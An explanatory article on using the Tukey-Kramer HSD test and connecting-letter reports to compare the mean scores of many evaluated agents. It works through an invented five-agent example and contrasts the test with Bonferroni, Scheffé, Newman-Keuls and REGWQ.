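# Tukey-Kramer HSD and connecting-letter reports for comparing many agents: what the groupings can and cannot establish

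## Why does comparing many agents need more than a table of averages?

The Tukey-Kramer test compares the averages of three or more groups, two at a time, while limiting the chance of even one false positive across all the comparisons. John Tukey devised the version for groups of equal size, often called the "honestly significant difference" (HSD) test, in the early 1950s. Tukey and Clyde Kramer separately extended it to groups of unequal size. Software often prints the results as a connecting-letter report, which gives each group one or more letters. Two groups that share no letter differ significantly. Agronomists have long compared crop varieties this way. The same arithmetic applies to agents, meaning any programs whose performance somebody scores, such as trained policies, agents built on language models, and simulated players. The observations are then runs, meaning scored trials of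 those agents.

Suppose an evaluator has scored five agents and produced the table below. The numbers are invented, and the same five agents are the example throughout.

| Agent | Mean score | Runs | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 30 | 1.8 |
| B | 66 | 30 | 1.8 |
| C | 62 | 5 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 30 | 1.8 |
| E | 50 | 30 | 1.8 |

The order of the averages in the second column might change if the evaluator ran everything again, though most people will read it as a ranking from A, the best, down to E. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that optimize programs, includes a small experiment in which eight agents ran three times on every task. The top two agents and the bottom one kept their places in all three rounds. Grok 4.6 beat GLM-5.3-Flash by 27.5% to 25.4% in the first round and lost to it by 24.9% to 29.1% in the third. The agents in fifth, sixth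 and seventh place also traded positions. The averages from any one round would not have shown which parts of the order would last.

### What the averages leave out

The **mean** is the sum of A's 30 scores divided by 30, which is 72. It estimates A's true mean, the value the average would settle at over an endless series of runs, which nobody can observe.

How good the estimate is depends first on how much an agent's scores vary from run to run. The **standard deviation** measures this variation. It is roughly the typical distance of a single run from its agent's mean. In the example it is 10 points for every agent, so if the scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of A's runs land between 62 and 82. Many of B's runs would beat many of A's.

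Averaging reduces much of that noise. The **standard error** is the standard deviation of the mean, or how much A's average would typically vary if the evaluator repeated all 30 runs. For independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. For A, that is 10/√30, or about 1.8 points. Agent C has only 5 runs, so its standard error is 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. The table of averages doesn't show that C's 62 is much less precise than D's 60.

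A gap between two agents inherits the noise of both. Its standard error is 10 × √(1/30 + 1/30), about 2.6 points, for two agents with 30 runs each, and about 4.8 points when one of the two is C. A gap should be judged against this standard error, but people sometimes use the standard deviation of individual runs instead. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) compares two language models, Gemma-4-E4B-It and Qwen3.5-9B, with mean scores of 0.7751 and 0.7790 on a benchmark called ACEBench, and notes that the gap is smaller than either model's standard deviation across 20 replicates (0.0104 and 0.0085). With enough replicates, though, a gap well below one standard deviation can still be real. If the replicates are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.003. The gap is then about 1.3 standard errors, which is unremarkable,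 so the paper's conclusion that the means alone cannot separate these two models still holds.

### Testing one pair

Agents A and B are 6 points apart. The **null hypothesis** is that they have the same true mean and the gap is due to chance. The **p-value** is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that A and B are equal. Six points is 2.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant, so the difference between A and B would be significant if they were tested on their own.

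A **confidence interval** is more informative than a p-value because it gives a range of true differences compatible with the data. For A minus B, the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 11.1 points. If the evaluation were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true difference. This interval excludes zero, which is equivalent to p < 0.05, but its width also shows that the size of A's lead is very uncertain.

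A test can be wrong in two ways. A **false positive** (Type I error) is finding that A and B differ when their true means are the same. A **false negative** (Type II error) is failing to find a difference that exists. **Power** is the probability of finding a real difference of a given size. If two agents with 30 runs each truly differ by 6 points, a 5% test of that one pair will detect the difference in slightly under two-thirds of evaluations. If one of the agents has only 5 runs, as C does, the test will detect it in less than a quarter.

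### Testing every pair

Comparing two agents takes one test, but a table of k agents contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Each agent can be paired with k − 1 others, and the product k(k − 1) counts every pair twice, so it is halved. Five agents make 10 pairs, ten make 45, and twenty make 190. The simplest plan is to test each pair at the 5% level and report every significant difference.

Suppose ten agents are all exactly equal. Each of the 45 tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the evaluator should expect 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the probability of reporting at least one difference where none exists would be 1 − 0.95^45, or about 0.90.

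The 0.90 is too high because the pairs share agents and so are not independent. SAS's *Multiple Comparisons*, part of the manual for that statistics package, calls it an upper bound. An agent with a lucky set of runs will tend to beat several others at once, so false positives tend to occur together. The average is still 2.25 per evaluation, but the false positives are concentrated in some evaluations, leaving others with none.

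There is a way to get the true figure. When every agent has the same number of runs, at least one pair passes exactly when the widest gap passes, and the widest gap is the one between the highest mean and the lowest. The question about 45 pairs therefore shrinks to a question about one quantity, the range of the ten means. With many runs, an unadjusted 5% test passes any gap larger than 1.96 standard errors of a difference, which is 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors of a single mean. The probability that the range of k equal agents exceeds this is

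1 − k ∫ φ(z) [Φ(z + 2.77) − Φ(z)]^(k−1) dz

where φ is the bell curve, Φ is the area under it to the left of a point, and the integral runs over all values of z. The integrand describes one agent landing at z and the other k − 1 landing no more than 2.77 above it; k appears in front because any of the agents could be the lowest. This is the many-runs limit of the studentized range, the distribution on which Tukey built his test.

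| Agents | Pairs | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one, if pairs were independent | True chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 45 | 2.25 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | over 0.999 | 0.92 |

Published figures roughly agree. *Multiple comparisons*, a set of course notes from Colorado State University, reports a simulation of four equal groups in which the chance of at least one false difference was nearer 0.20 than the 0.265 given by the independence formula. *Mean Comparisons*, by Moore, Mowers and colleagues, cites older values of 0.60 for ten groups and 0.90 for twenty. Correcting for shared agents is worthwhile, but with ten equal agents the evaluator will still report a false difference more often than not.

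Some statisticians don't regard this as a fault. Carmer and Walker, in *Pairwise multiple comparisons of treatment means in agronomic research* (1985), recommend unadjusted tests whenever the individual pair is of interest. They imagine an experimenter who compares 15 crop varieties through 105 separate two-variety trials. If the varieties are all equal, the chance of at least one false positive is 0.9954. Testing all 15 in one joint trial with four replications lowers that chance to about 0.78. Yet the joint trial is the one that draws criticism for its error rate, even though it is the more efficient design.

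That's a fair point for someone who decided beforehand to compare only A and B. Readers of a table of agents are seldom in that position, because they see all the means first and notice the largest gaps. The University of Vermont's *Multiple Comparisons Among Treatment Means*, a textbook chapter, works through an example with five groups whose true means are equal, where one of the 10 pairwise differences is significant by chance. A researcher who chose one pair in advance has a one in ten chance of having chosen that pair, while one who looks at the means and then tests the largest gap is certain to choose it. The second researcher may test only one pair, but has in effect made all 10 comparisons by eye.

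### The test and the letters

The Tukey-Kramer test addresses this problem by comparing the gap between each pair of agents with a stricter threshold, taken from the distribution of the range. If the test's assumptions hold, the chance of even one false positive among all the pairs stays at or below 5%. The test reports whether each pair differs significantly, so ten agents produce 45 results, which few readers will work through. A letter display (another name for the connecting-letter report) condenses these results into a few letters beside each agent. According to the documentation for JMP, a statistics package that offers such a report, two groups differ significantly if and only if they share no letter.

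People who evaluate agents already use the test. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) applies it to three versions of a dialogue model. The base version's final score differed significantly from those of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other (a gap of 0.21 points, p = 0.08, interval −0.02 to 0.43). *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it on 30 results from three learning algorithms to find out which algorithms differ, after an overall test had shown only that some do. rlberry, a software library for reinforcement-learning experiments, uses it by default to compare trained agents.

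Papers that use a significance test don't always use it correctly. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compares four agent designs on synthetic data and reports that the "Hybrid" design completed significantly more tasks than the "Tool-Augmented" one, 88.8% against 85.1%. The paper's variance table is based on five domain averages per design. Given the spread in that table, a Tukey test would require a gap of about 8.5 percentage points, so the 3.7-point gap should not have been reported as significant.

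For the invented example, the finished display looks like this:

| Agent | Mean score | Runs | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 30 | a |
| B | 66 | 30 | ab |
| C | 62 | 5 | abc |
| D | 60 | 30 | b |
| E | 50 | 30 | c |

Unadjusted 5% tests would have separated 8 of the 10 pairs. The Tukey-Kramer test separates 4: A from D, and E from each of A, B and D. A and B differed significantly when tested alone (p = 0.02), but now share the letter a. Agent C shares a letter with every other agent. The test does not separate C from E, which are 12 points apart, but does separate D from E, which are only 10 points apart.

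## How does the Tukey-Kramer test decide whether two agents differ?

An ordinary test of one pair divides the difference between two means by its standard error and counts the difference as significant if the result is above about 2. The Tukey-Kramer test does the same division but uses a higher cutoff, 2.77 for the five agents in the example. The cutoff depends on how far apart the best and worst of several equally good agents are likely to score by chance.

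### A cutoff for the widest gap

Suppose k agents have n runs each and all their true means are equal. As the previous section explained, a false positive then occurs exactly when the widest gap between sample means exceeds the cutoff. An evaluator can therefore control false positives across all pairs at once by choosing a cutoff that the widest gap exceeds in only 5% of such evaluations.

The cutoff has to grow with the noise in the scores, which the evaluator must estimate from the runs. The **pooled standard deviation**, s, combines the run-to-run spread of all the agents, on the assumption that they share the same true spread:

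s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + … + (n_k − 1)s_k²] / (N − k)

s₁ is the standard deviation of the first agent's runs, n₁ is its number of runs, and N is the total number of runs. The divisor N − k is the **error degrees of freedom**, or ν, which measures how much information the data provide about the spread. Each agent reduces ν by one because the evaluator measures its runs against their own average instead of the unknown true mean. In the example, 125 runs and 5 agents give ν = 125 − 5 = 120.

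The **studentized range** is the widest gap divided by the estimated standard error of one mean:

Q = (highest mean − lowest mean) / (s/√n)

The cutoff q is the value that Q exceeds with probability 5% when all the true means are equal. Ivanchenko and Yamnenko (2026), in *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures*, give the probability that Q stays below any value q as

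P(Q ≤ q) = ∫ { k ∫ φ(x) [Φ(x + qw) − Φ(x)]^(k−1) dx } f_ν(w) dw

The part in braces is the probability, from the previous section, that k equal agents all fall within a given distance of each other. That distance is now qw, where w is the ratio of the estimated standard deviation s to the true one. The outer integral averages this probability over the possible values of w, using its density f_ν. When s is too small, w is below 1 and differences due to chance are more likely to exceed the test's threshold, so q must be large enough to allow for this.

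It follows that q rises with the number of agents and falls as the degrees of freedom increase. Ivanchenko and Yamnenko tabulate the cutoff as q/√2, which is its size in standard errors of a difference:

| Agents | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q/√2, unlimited degrees of freedom | 2.34 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 3.03 |
| q/√2, 5 degrees of freedom | 3.25 | 3.69 | 4.01 | 4.27 | 4.48 | 4.65 |

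With five agents and two runs each, the test has only 5 degrees of freedom. If the standard deviation is 10 points, two agents' means would have to be about 40 points apart to differ significantly.

With equal run counts, two agents differ significantly if the gap between their means is at least q × s/√n. This threshold keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even when some agents really do differ. The error in each agent's mean is its observed mean minus its true mean, and the range of these errors has the same distribution whatever the true means are. In 95% of evaluations, no two errors are more than q × s/√n apart, so every observed gap is within that distance of the true gap. Subtracting the threshold from each observed gap and adding it therefore gives the ends of **simultaneous confidence intervals**, which all contain the true differences in 95% of evaluations. A pair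 differs significantly when its interval excludes zero.

### The rule for unequal run counts

The Tukey-Kramer rule gives each pair its own threshold. Agents i and j differ significantly if

|mean_i − mean_j| ≥ (q/√2) × s × √(1/n_i + 1/n_j)

Everything after q/√2 is the standard error of the difference. q is measured in standard errors of a single mean, and dividing it by √2 converts it to standard errors of the difference, which are √2 times as large when two agents have the same number of runs. If n_i and n_j are both n, the two factors of √2 cancel and the expression simplifies to q × s/√n.

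Software differs in which number it prints. JMP's *Means Comparisons Reports* (2024) defines q* as q/√2, while many printed tables list q itself. For five agents and 120 degrees of freedom, q is about 3.92 and q* about 2.77. (By coincidence, 2.77 was also the unadjusted cutoff in the previous section, but there it was in standard errors of a single mean.)

Confusing 3.92 with 2.77 can change the results. An evaluator who uses 3.92 where 2.77 belongs gets a threshold of 10.1 points for agents with 30 runs and misses the 10-point difference between D and E. Using 2.77 in the equal-size formula gives a threshold of 5.1 points, about the same as making no correction.

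### The ten results in the example

The standard error of the difference is 2.58 points for two agents with 30 runs each, so the threshold is 2.77 × 2.58, or about 7.15. For any pair that includes C, the standard error is 4.83 and the threshold is about 13.4.

| Pair | Gap | Gap in standard errors | Threshold | Simultaneous 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 6 | 2.32 | 7.15 | −1.2 to 13.2 | no |
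| A–C | 10 | 2.07 | 13.4 | −3.4 to 23.4 | no |
| A–D | 12 | 4.65 | 7.15 | 4.8 to 19.2 | yes |
| A–E | 22 | 8.52 | 7.15 | 14.8 to 29.2 | yes |
| B–C | 4 | 0.83 | 13.4 | −9.4 to 17.4 | no |
| B–D | 6 | 2.32 | 7.15 | −1.2 to 13.2 | no |
| B–E | 16 | 6.20 | 7.15 | 8.8 to 23.2 | yes |
| C–D | 2 | 0.41 | 13.4 | −11.4 to 15.4 | no |
| C–E | 12 | 2.48 | 13.4 | −1.4 to 25.4 | no |
| D–E | 10 | 3.87 | 7.15 | 2.8 to 17.2 | yes |

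The simultaneous interval for A minus B is about 40% wider than the interval from testing that pair alone, and only the simultaneous interval includes zero. On this evidence, A could be anywhere from about 1 point worse than B to 13 points better. The simultaneous interval for C minus E is almost twice as wide as the one for A minus B, from −1.4 to 25.4. Nearly all of it lies above zero, so this result doesn't suggest that C and E perform alike.

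Most of that width comes from C having only five runs, so adding runs of E would barely reduce it. If E had 300 runs instead of 30, the threshold for C and E would fall only to about 12.4 points, which is still larger than the gap of 12.

### Why unequal run counts needed a proof

When run counts are unequal, each pair has its own threshold, and the widest gap no longer decides whether any pair passes. What matters now is the largest ratio of a gap to its own standard error, which *Abstract tubes associated with perturbed polyhedra with applications to multidimensional normal probability* (2011) writes as

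T = max |X_i − X_j| / √(σ_i² + σ_j²)

where X_i is an agent's mean and σ_i is the standard error of that mean. The distribution of T depends on the whole list of run counts, and the table of q was computed for equal ones. The Tukey-Kramer rule takes its cutoff from that table anyway. This is safe only if unequal counts never make T exceed q/√2 more often than equal counts do.

Tukey believed that the adjustment for unequal group sizes never raises the family-wise error rate above its nominal level. Benjamini and Braun (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons*, trace the idea to a 1953 monograph that Tukey never formally published and sent out only on request. There he called the adjustment "apparently in the conservative direction", but gave no proof. Kramer, who didn't know of this work, published a similar rule in 1956. That same year Kurtz, a doctoral student of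 Tukey's, proved the claim for three groups, and for four groups of nearly equal size.

Benjamini and Braun describe the adjustment as replacing n with (n_i + n_j)/2, the ordinary average of the two run counts. This looks like a slip, because the more general formula they give later agrees with the rule above, which averages 1/n_i and 1/n_j. For C and E, using the ordinary average of 17.5 runs would lower the threshold to 9.4 points and make their 12-point gap significant.

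Some statisticians were wary of Kramer's rule because it lacked a general proof. Miller's influential 1966 textbook recommended Scheffé's method (described below) instead, and others developed new procedures for unequal groups. Meanwhile, simulations favoured Kramer's rule. Smith (1971), in *The effect of unequal group size on Tukey's HSD procedure*, compared three ways of adjusting for unequal sizes and found that only Kramer's consistently kept the actual error rate close to the nominal one. Dunnett's 1980 simulations also supported Kramer's rule.

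Brown, in *A Proof That Kramer's Multiple Comparison Procedure for Differences Between Treatment Means* (1979), proved that the test is conservative for three, four and five groups, which covers the five agents in the example. Hayter, in *A Proof of the Conjecture that the Tukey-Kramer Multiple Comparisons Procedure is Conservative* (1984), proved it for any number of groups and any group sizes. The theorem assumes independent runs, scores that follow the bell curve, and the same true spread for every agent. Real evaluations can violate any of these assumptions. The proof allows agents to have different numbers of runs, but it doesn't cover agents whose scores differ in spread.

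### How conservative is the test?

A **conservative** test has a true error rate at or below its nominal rate. The Tukey-Kramer test is conservative because its chance of at least one false positive is exactly 5% when run counts are equal and at most 5% when they are not. With unequal counts, its thresholds are slightly higher than necessary, which reduces its power.

Tukey's cutoff is usually only slightly larger than necessary. Ivanchenko and Yamnenko computed the exact cutoff for five groups whose means have variances in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 2.5 : 3, as they would for agents with 60, 40, 30, 24 and 20 runs. When the standard deviation is known, a cutoff of 2.719 is enough, and Tukey's is 2.728. The run counts in the example are more uneven, with one agent at 5 and the rest at 30. Again treating the standard deviation as known, integrating over the possible positions of the five means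 gives a true familywise error rate of about 4.6%.

Seo and Nishiyama, in *The Multivariate Tukey-Kramer Multiple Comparison Procedure Among Four Correlated Mean Vectors*, simulated a more unequal case, using ten batches of a million data sets. The variances of their four means were 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, which corresponds to run counts in the ratio 1:2:10:20. With 20 degrees of freedom, the necessary cutoff was 2.762 and Tukey's was 2.799, so the thresholds were 1.3% too high. Interpolating in their table gives a true error rate of about 4.6% here too.

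The test would become much more conservative only if the run counts were unrealistically unequal. With five agents, each having vastly more runs than the one before, nearly all the noise in every pair would come from the agent with fewer runs. The ten comparisons would then amount to four independent ones, and the error rate would fall to about 2.5%. Somerville's *On The Conservatism Of The Tukey-Kramer Multiple Comparison Procedure* (1993) derives correct intervals for a limiting configuration of group sizes and conjectures that the test is most conservative there.

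### The wider conjecture, for correlated means

Hayter's theorem covers agents whose means are independent of one another. Means are correlated when something moves them up or down together, for instance when all the agents attempt the same tasks. Tukey had made a bolder conjecture about these cases too. Let s²d_ij be the estimated variance of the difference between two means, which takes their correlation into account. The rule becomes

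|mean_i − mean_j| ≥ (q/√2) × s × √d_ij

and the conjecture is that it remains conservative whatever the pattern of correlations. For independent means, d_ij is just 1/n_i + 1/n_j.

Benjamini and Braun list the cases that had been proved by 2002, when the general case was still open. Hochberg showed in 1974 that the rule is exact if d_ij is the same for every pair. That condition would hold if each task raised or lowered all the agents' scores by the same amount, since such shifts cancel when the evaluator subtracts one agent's mean from another's. Brown proved the conjecture for three means in 1984. In 1989 Hayter extended the proof to any number of means, provided that d_ij can be written as a_i + a_j, with one constant for each agent.

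Seo and Nishiyama later offered a proof for four means, and *On the simultaneous confidence procedure for multiple comparisons with a control* (Nishiyama, 2007) treats that case as settled. The argument is less secure than Hayter's because its central step relies on figures drawn for a single illustrative cutoff. Their simulations agree with the conjecture and also suggest how conservative correlation can make the intervals. In the most extreme pattern for four means, with 20 degrees of freedom, the 95% intervals would all contain the true differences at once about 98.9% of the time.

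There still seems to be no general proof. Ivanchenko and Yamnenko (October 2026) don't cite one and instead calculate the exact cutoff case by case. They examine seven patterns of unequal variance or correlation, with three to eight means and either 5 or infinite degrees of freedom. In all 84 cases the exact cutoff is below Tukey's, by at most about a tenth. That is good evidence for patterns like theirs, which include correlations that fade over time and trends that differ from subject to subject. An evaluator with correlated means can reasonably use the rule as long as the standard errors reflect the correlation, because the conjecture doesn't cover correlated means treated as independent.

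### Bonferroni and Scheffé

Other methods also control the familywise error rate for all pairs, and they differ from Tukey-Kramer only in the cutoff. The **Bonferroni** method divides the 5% equally among the comparisons, so it tests each of the ten pairs at the 0.5% level. This works because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. That sum counts an evaluation with three false positives three times, so the cutoff is a little higher than necessary. The Šidák method is slightly less strict and lowers the cutoff in the example from 2.86 to 2.85.

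**Scheffé's** method covers every contrast, including pairwise comparisons. A contrast is any comparison between weighted averages of agents, such as the average of A and B against the average of C, D and E. The cutoff is √((k − 1)F), where F is the 5% critical value of the overall analysis-of-variance test with k − 1 and ν degrees of freedom.

| Method | Cutoff in standard errors | Threshold, 30 runs each | Threshold, pairs with C |
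|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 1.98 | 5.11 | 9.56 |
| Tukey-Kramer | 2.77 | 7.15 | 13.38 |
| Bonferroni | 2.86 | 7.38 | 13.81 |
| Scheffé | 3.13 | 8.08 | 15.11 |

All three adjusted methods separate the same four pairs here, but they differ in how many runs an evaluator needs. Matching Tukey-Kramer's threshold would take about 28% more runs per agent with Scheffé and about 7% more with Bonferroni. The gap between Scheffé and the others widens as agents are added. For 20 agents with many runs each, the cutoffs are 3.54 for Tukey-Kramer, 3.65 for Bonferroni and 5.49 for Scheffé, so matching Tukey-Kramer's threshold with Scheffé would take about 2.4 times as many runs.

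When run counts are equal, Tukey's intervals are the shortest possible for a method that gives every pair the same interval width at the same joint confidence level, according to *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018). With unequal counts, Tukey-Kramer is no longer exactly optimal, but according to SAS it is still more powerful for pairwise comparisons than Bonferroni, Šidák or Scheffé.

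Scheffé's method suits an evaluator who wants to look at the scores first and then compare whichever combinations of agents seem interesting. If the overall F test, which checks for any differences among the means, is not significant, no contrast will be significant under Scheffé's method, but a pair can still be significant under the Tukey-Kramer test. The Tukey-Kramer test controls the error rate without a preliminary F test, so running it only after a significant F test reduces power with no benefit.

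Bonferroni is the better choice when the evaluator cares about only a few pairs and chooses them before seeing the scores. In the example, its threshold is lower than Tukey-Kramer's for up to seven such pairs. With two pairs, one of them A against B, the threshold would be 5.9 points, so A's 6-point lead over B would be significant. Benjamini and Braun find much the same advice in Tukey's work, which treats the allowable error rate as a limited amount to divide among the comparisons that matter.

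## What does a 5% familywise error rate promise?

Suppose an evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times with the same agents, fresh runs and the same analysis. If the assumptions of the Tukey-Kramer test hold, at most 5% of the resulting reports will contain a false difference, meaning a significant result for two agents whose true means are equal. The percentage of reports with at least one false difference, whether one or six, is the **familywise error rate**. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, writes it as P(V > 0), where V is the number of false positives in one report.

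The 5% rate applies to the whole set of pairs, so the risk for any single pair is much smaller. With the five agents in the example, the test would falsely separate a particular pair of equal agents in about 1 report in 150.

### What the rate doesn't cover

The 5% limits the chance that a report will contain any false difference, but people often take it to be the chance that a given significant difference is false. In an invented example, a laboratory publishes 1,000 reports. In 900 of them all the agents are truly equal, and the test finds at least one false difference in 45. In the other 100 some agents do differ, and the test detects a real difference in 50. Of the 95 reports with a significant result, nearly half are wrong, although the familywise error rate never exceeded 5%.

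In *The Pairwise Multiple Comparison Multiplicity Problem*, Keselman, Cribbie and Holland cite a similar misconception, that on average only 5% of the declared differences are false. But if all the agents are equal, every declared difference is false. Hemerik similarly notes that there is at least a 95% chance before the runs that the report will contain no false difference, but that this figure no longer applies once the evaluator knows the report contains a significant result.

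Nor does the rate limit missed differences. A test that never found any difference would have a familywise error rate of zero.

### When only some agents are equal

A procedure has **weak control** if it keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5% when all the agents are equal. It has **strong control** if it does so no matter which agents are equal. Evaluators need strong control because they rarely believe all their agents are equal.

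One popular procedure, which has only weak control, starts with an overall F test and, if it is significant, compares every pair with unadjusted 5% tests. When all the agents are equal, the F test stops the analysis 95% of the time. But in an example from SAS, nine of ten agents are equal and the tenth is far from the rest. The outlier makes the F test significant almost every time, so the 36 pairs among the nine equal agents are then compared without adjustment. Treating these 36 tests as independent, SAS puts the chance of a false difference at no more than 0.84. With many runs, the true figure is about 0.57. Adding a random policy to a benchmark as a baseline could easily create this situation.

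The recipe does work for three agents. If one differs from the other two, only one pair of equal agents remains, and a single test at the 5% level has a 5% error rate.

The Tukey-Kramer test has strong control by itself. In SAS's example, its error rate would be about 4%, because it would still use the cutoff for ten agents when only nine are equal. Requiring a significant F test first would only reduce power. In another invented example, ten agents have 30 runs each and a standard deviation of 10. Eight sample means are exactly 60, and the other two are 64.5 and 55.5. The 9-point gap between the extremes exceeds the Tukey threshold of about 8.2, but the F statistic is 1.35, well below the critical value of 1.91, because it averages the two unusual agents with eight whose means are identical.

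The Newman-Keuls procedure fails in a less obvious way. It first tests the widest gap with Tukey's cutoff for all ten means. If that gap is significant, it tests sets of nine neighbouring means with the lower cutoff for nine, then sets of eight, and so on down to pairs of neighbours, where the cutoff is the same as in an unadjusted test. When all ten agents are equal, the first step holds the error rate at 5%.

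Suppose the ten agents form five pairs, with equal means within each pair and large differences between pairs. With enough runs, the procedure detects a difference in every set of three or more means, so it always goes on to test each pair. These are five independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level, so the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With the Tukey-Kramer test, the chance would be about 0.8%.

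That 0.8% is far below the permitted 5%, which leaves room for a more powerful method. REGWQ, which Hemerik calls the Tukey-Welsch procedure, also works down from the full set, but it uses stricter levels for small sets. With k agents, it tests a set of p means at the level 1 − 0.95^(p/k), except that it tests the full set and sets of k − 1 means at 5%. A pair among ten agents is therefore tested at about 1%, and the error rate in the five-pair case is exactly 5%.

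### The same letters from different tests

All of these procedures can produce a letter display. JMP offers the same connecting-letter report for unadjusted t tests, Tukey's test and Newman-Keuls, with a caution that Newman-Keuls does not control the familywise error rate. Duncan's multiple range test, another step-down procedure, tests a set of p means at level 1 − 0.95^(p−1), which rises with p. According to SAS, studies that reported more power for Duncan's test than for Tukey's did not account for its higher rate of false positives.

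The table shows the results of five procedures on agents A, B, D and E from the running example. It leaves out C so that every agent has 30 runs. The last two columns give the highest familywise error rate that each procedure can reach when its nominal level is 5% and the agents have many runs.

| Procedure | A | B | D | E | Highest rate, 4 agents | Highest rate, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
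| Unadjusted t tests | a | b | c | d | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Duncan | a | b | c | d | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Newman-Keuls | a | b | c | d | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| REGWQ | a | b | c | d | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tukey-Kramer | a | ab | b | c | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Four of the procedures give identical letters, but the highest error rate among them is four times the lowest. Readers can't tell the error rate from the letters, so a report has to name its test as well as its significance level. A note such as "Letters show significant differences (p < 0.05)" leaves out the test.

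REGWQ has strong control of the familywise error rate and separates A from B, whereas Tukey-Kramer does not separate them. SAS recommends REGWQ to people who don't need confidence intervals. Tukey-Kramer provides a confidence interval for each difference, which can also be used to determine the direction of the difference.

### Which agent is better

A two-sided test checks only whether two means differ, but readers of a significant result naturally conclude that the agent with the higher sample mean is better. *AdaStop* (2023), which presents a method for comparing reinforcement-learning agents, calls it a **type III error** when the true difference runs the other way. The familywise error rate doesn't count these errors, so the chance of at least one false or wrongly directed claim can exceed 5% even when the familywise error rate does not, as *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023)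 points out.

Tukey's intervals protect against both. The interval for A minus D runs from 4.8 to 19.2, so A is ahead of D at every value in it. In 95% of evaluations, all the intervals contain the true differences, so every significant difference is also in the right direction.

*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* notes that nobody has proved that step-down versions of Tukey's test, including REGWQ, protect against type III errors, although some authors believe they do. Benjamini and Braun describe the results of stepwise methods as "confident directions". *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks* offers an alternative with a proof. The method treats "A is no better than D" and "D is no better than A" as separate hypotheses, starts with Tukey's cutoff, and recalculates a lower cutoff after each round of rejections.

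*AdaStop* says that type III errors, in which a test declares the worse agent better, are often negligible. That seems right for a single pair. Even if two of the five agents in the example were almost exactly equal, the Tukey-Kramer test would make this error for that pair in only about 1 report in 300.

Tukey thought the only real question about two means was which is larger. He argued that they always differ at some decimal place, so nobody can falsely reject a null hypothesis of exact equality. *On Stepwise Control of Directional Errors under Independence and Some Dependence* (2016) quotes him as asking instead whether "we tell the direction" of the difference. For two nearly equal means, half of the false alarms point the right way by chance. Tukey therefore described a 5% test as having a 2.5% directional error and, Benjamini and Braun report, was satisfied with an overall level of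 10%. His argument applies well to agents, because two different programs will hardly ever have identical true means. On this view, the useful part of the guarantee is that at most 5% of reports call the worse of two agents the better one.

### Results depend on the other agents

The Tukey-Kramer cutoff rises with the number of agents, so the result for one pair depends on how many other agents are in the report. The table gives the cutoff for large samples and the difference in means at which two agents would be declared different, if each has 30 runs and the standard deviation is 10.

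| Agents in the report | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff in standard errors (q/√2) | 1.96 | 2.73 | 3.16 | 3.54 |
| Gap needed, in points | 5.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 9.2 |

A and B are 2.32 standard errors apart, which is a significant difference in a report on those two alone. Adding D to the report raises the cutoff to about 2.38, so A and B now share a letter even though neither has any new runs. D and E, which are 3.87 standard errors apart, would still differ significantly in a report on 20 agents.

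When each agent has few runs, adding agents can make the test less strict, because their runs improve the estimate of the standard deviation. With two runs each, the cutoff is 4.30 for two agents and 4.01 for five.

*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) describes this dependence as a serious flaw. The paper uses published results of time-series classifiers on 108 datasets and a different test, Wilcoxon's, with Holm's correction, a stepwise refinement of Bonferroni. One experiment kept four classifiers fixed and added four others from a pool of 19. Across all 3,876 possible choices of the added classifiers, the fixed four showed four different patterns of significance, which occurred 123, 1,876, 680 and 1,197 times. A researcher could exploit this by adding algorithms until a new method is "not significantly worse" than the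 best existing one.

Holm's correction is easier to manipulate than Tukey's test, because its cutoff for one pair depends on the p-values of the others. Tukey's cutoff depends only on the number of agents and the degrees of freedom, so replacing a weak agent with a strong one doesn't affect the results for the remaining pairs if the new agent has the same number of runs and the same spread. Someone can still manipulate Tukey's test by changing the number of agents.

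Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose a Multiple Comparison Matrix instead. For each pair of algorithms, it lists the mean difference, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and an unadjusted p-value. None of these changes when other algorithms are added or removed. The matrix also orders the algorithms by average score, whereas the diagrams it replaces use average rank, which depends on the other algorithms included. In their example with five classifiers, the p-value for MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime is 0.0149. The matrix prints it in bold because it is below 0.05, but the difference is not significant after Holm's correction.

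The matrix gains its stability by deliberately giving up control of the familywise error rate. Its design puts the risk of error for each pair ahead of the risk for the whole study, and its p-values are meant to describe the benchmark results, with no claim about new data. Like any unadjusted test, it suits a reader who chose one pair in advance, but not one who scans 45 p-values for those in bold. An evaluator can serve both readers by fixing the list of agents before scoring them and printing unadjusted intervals beside the simultaneous ones. Tukey suggested plotting both kinds together.

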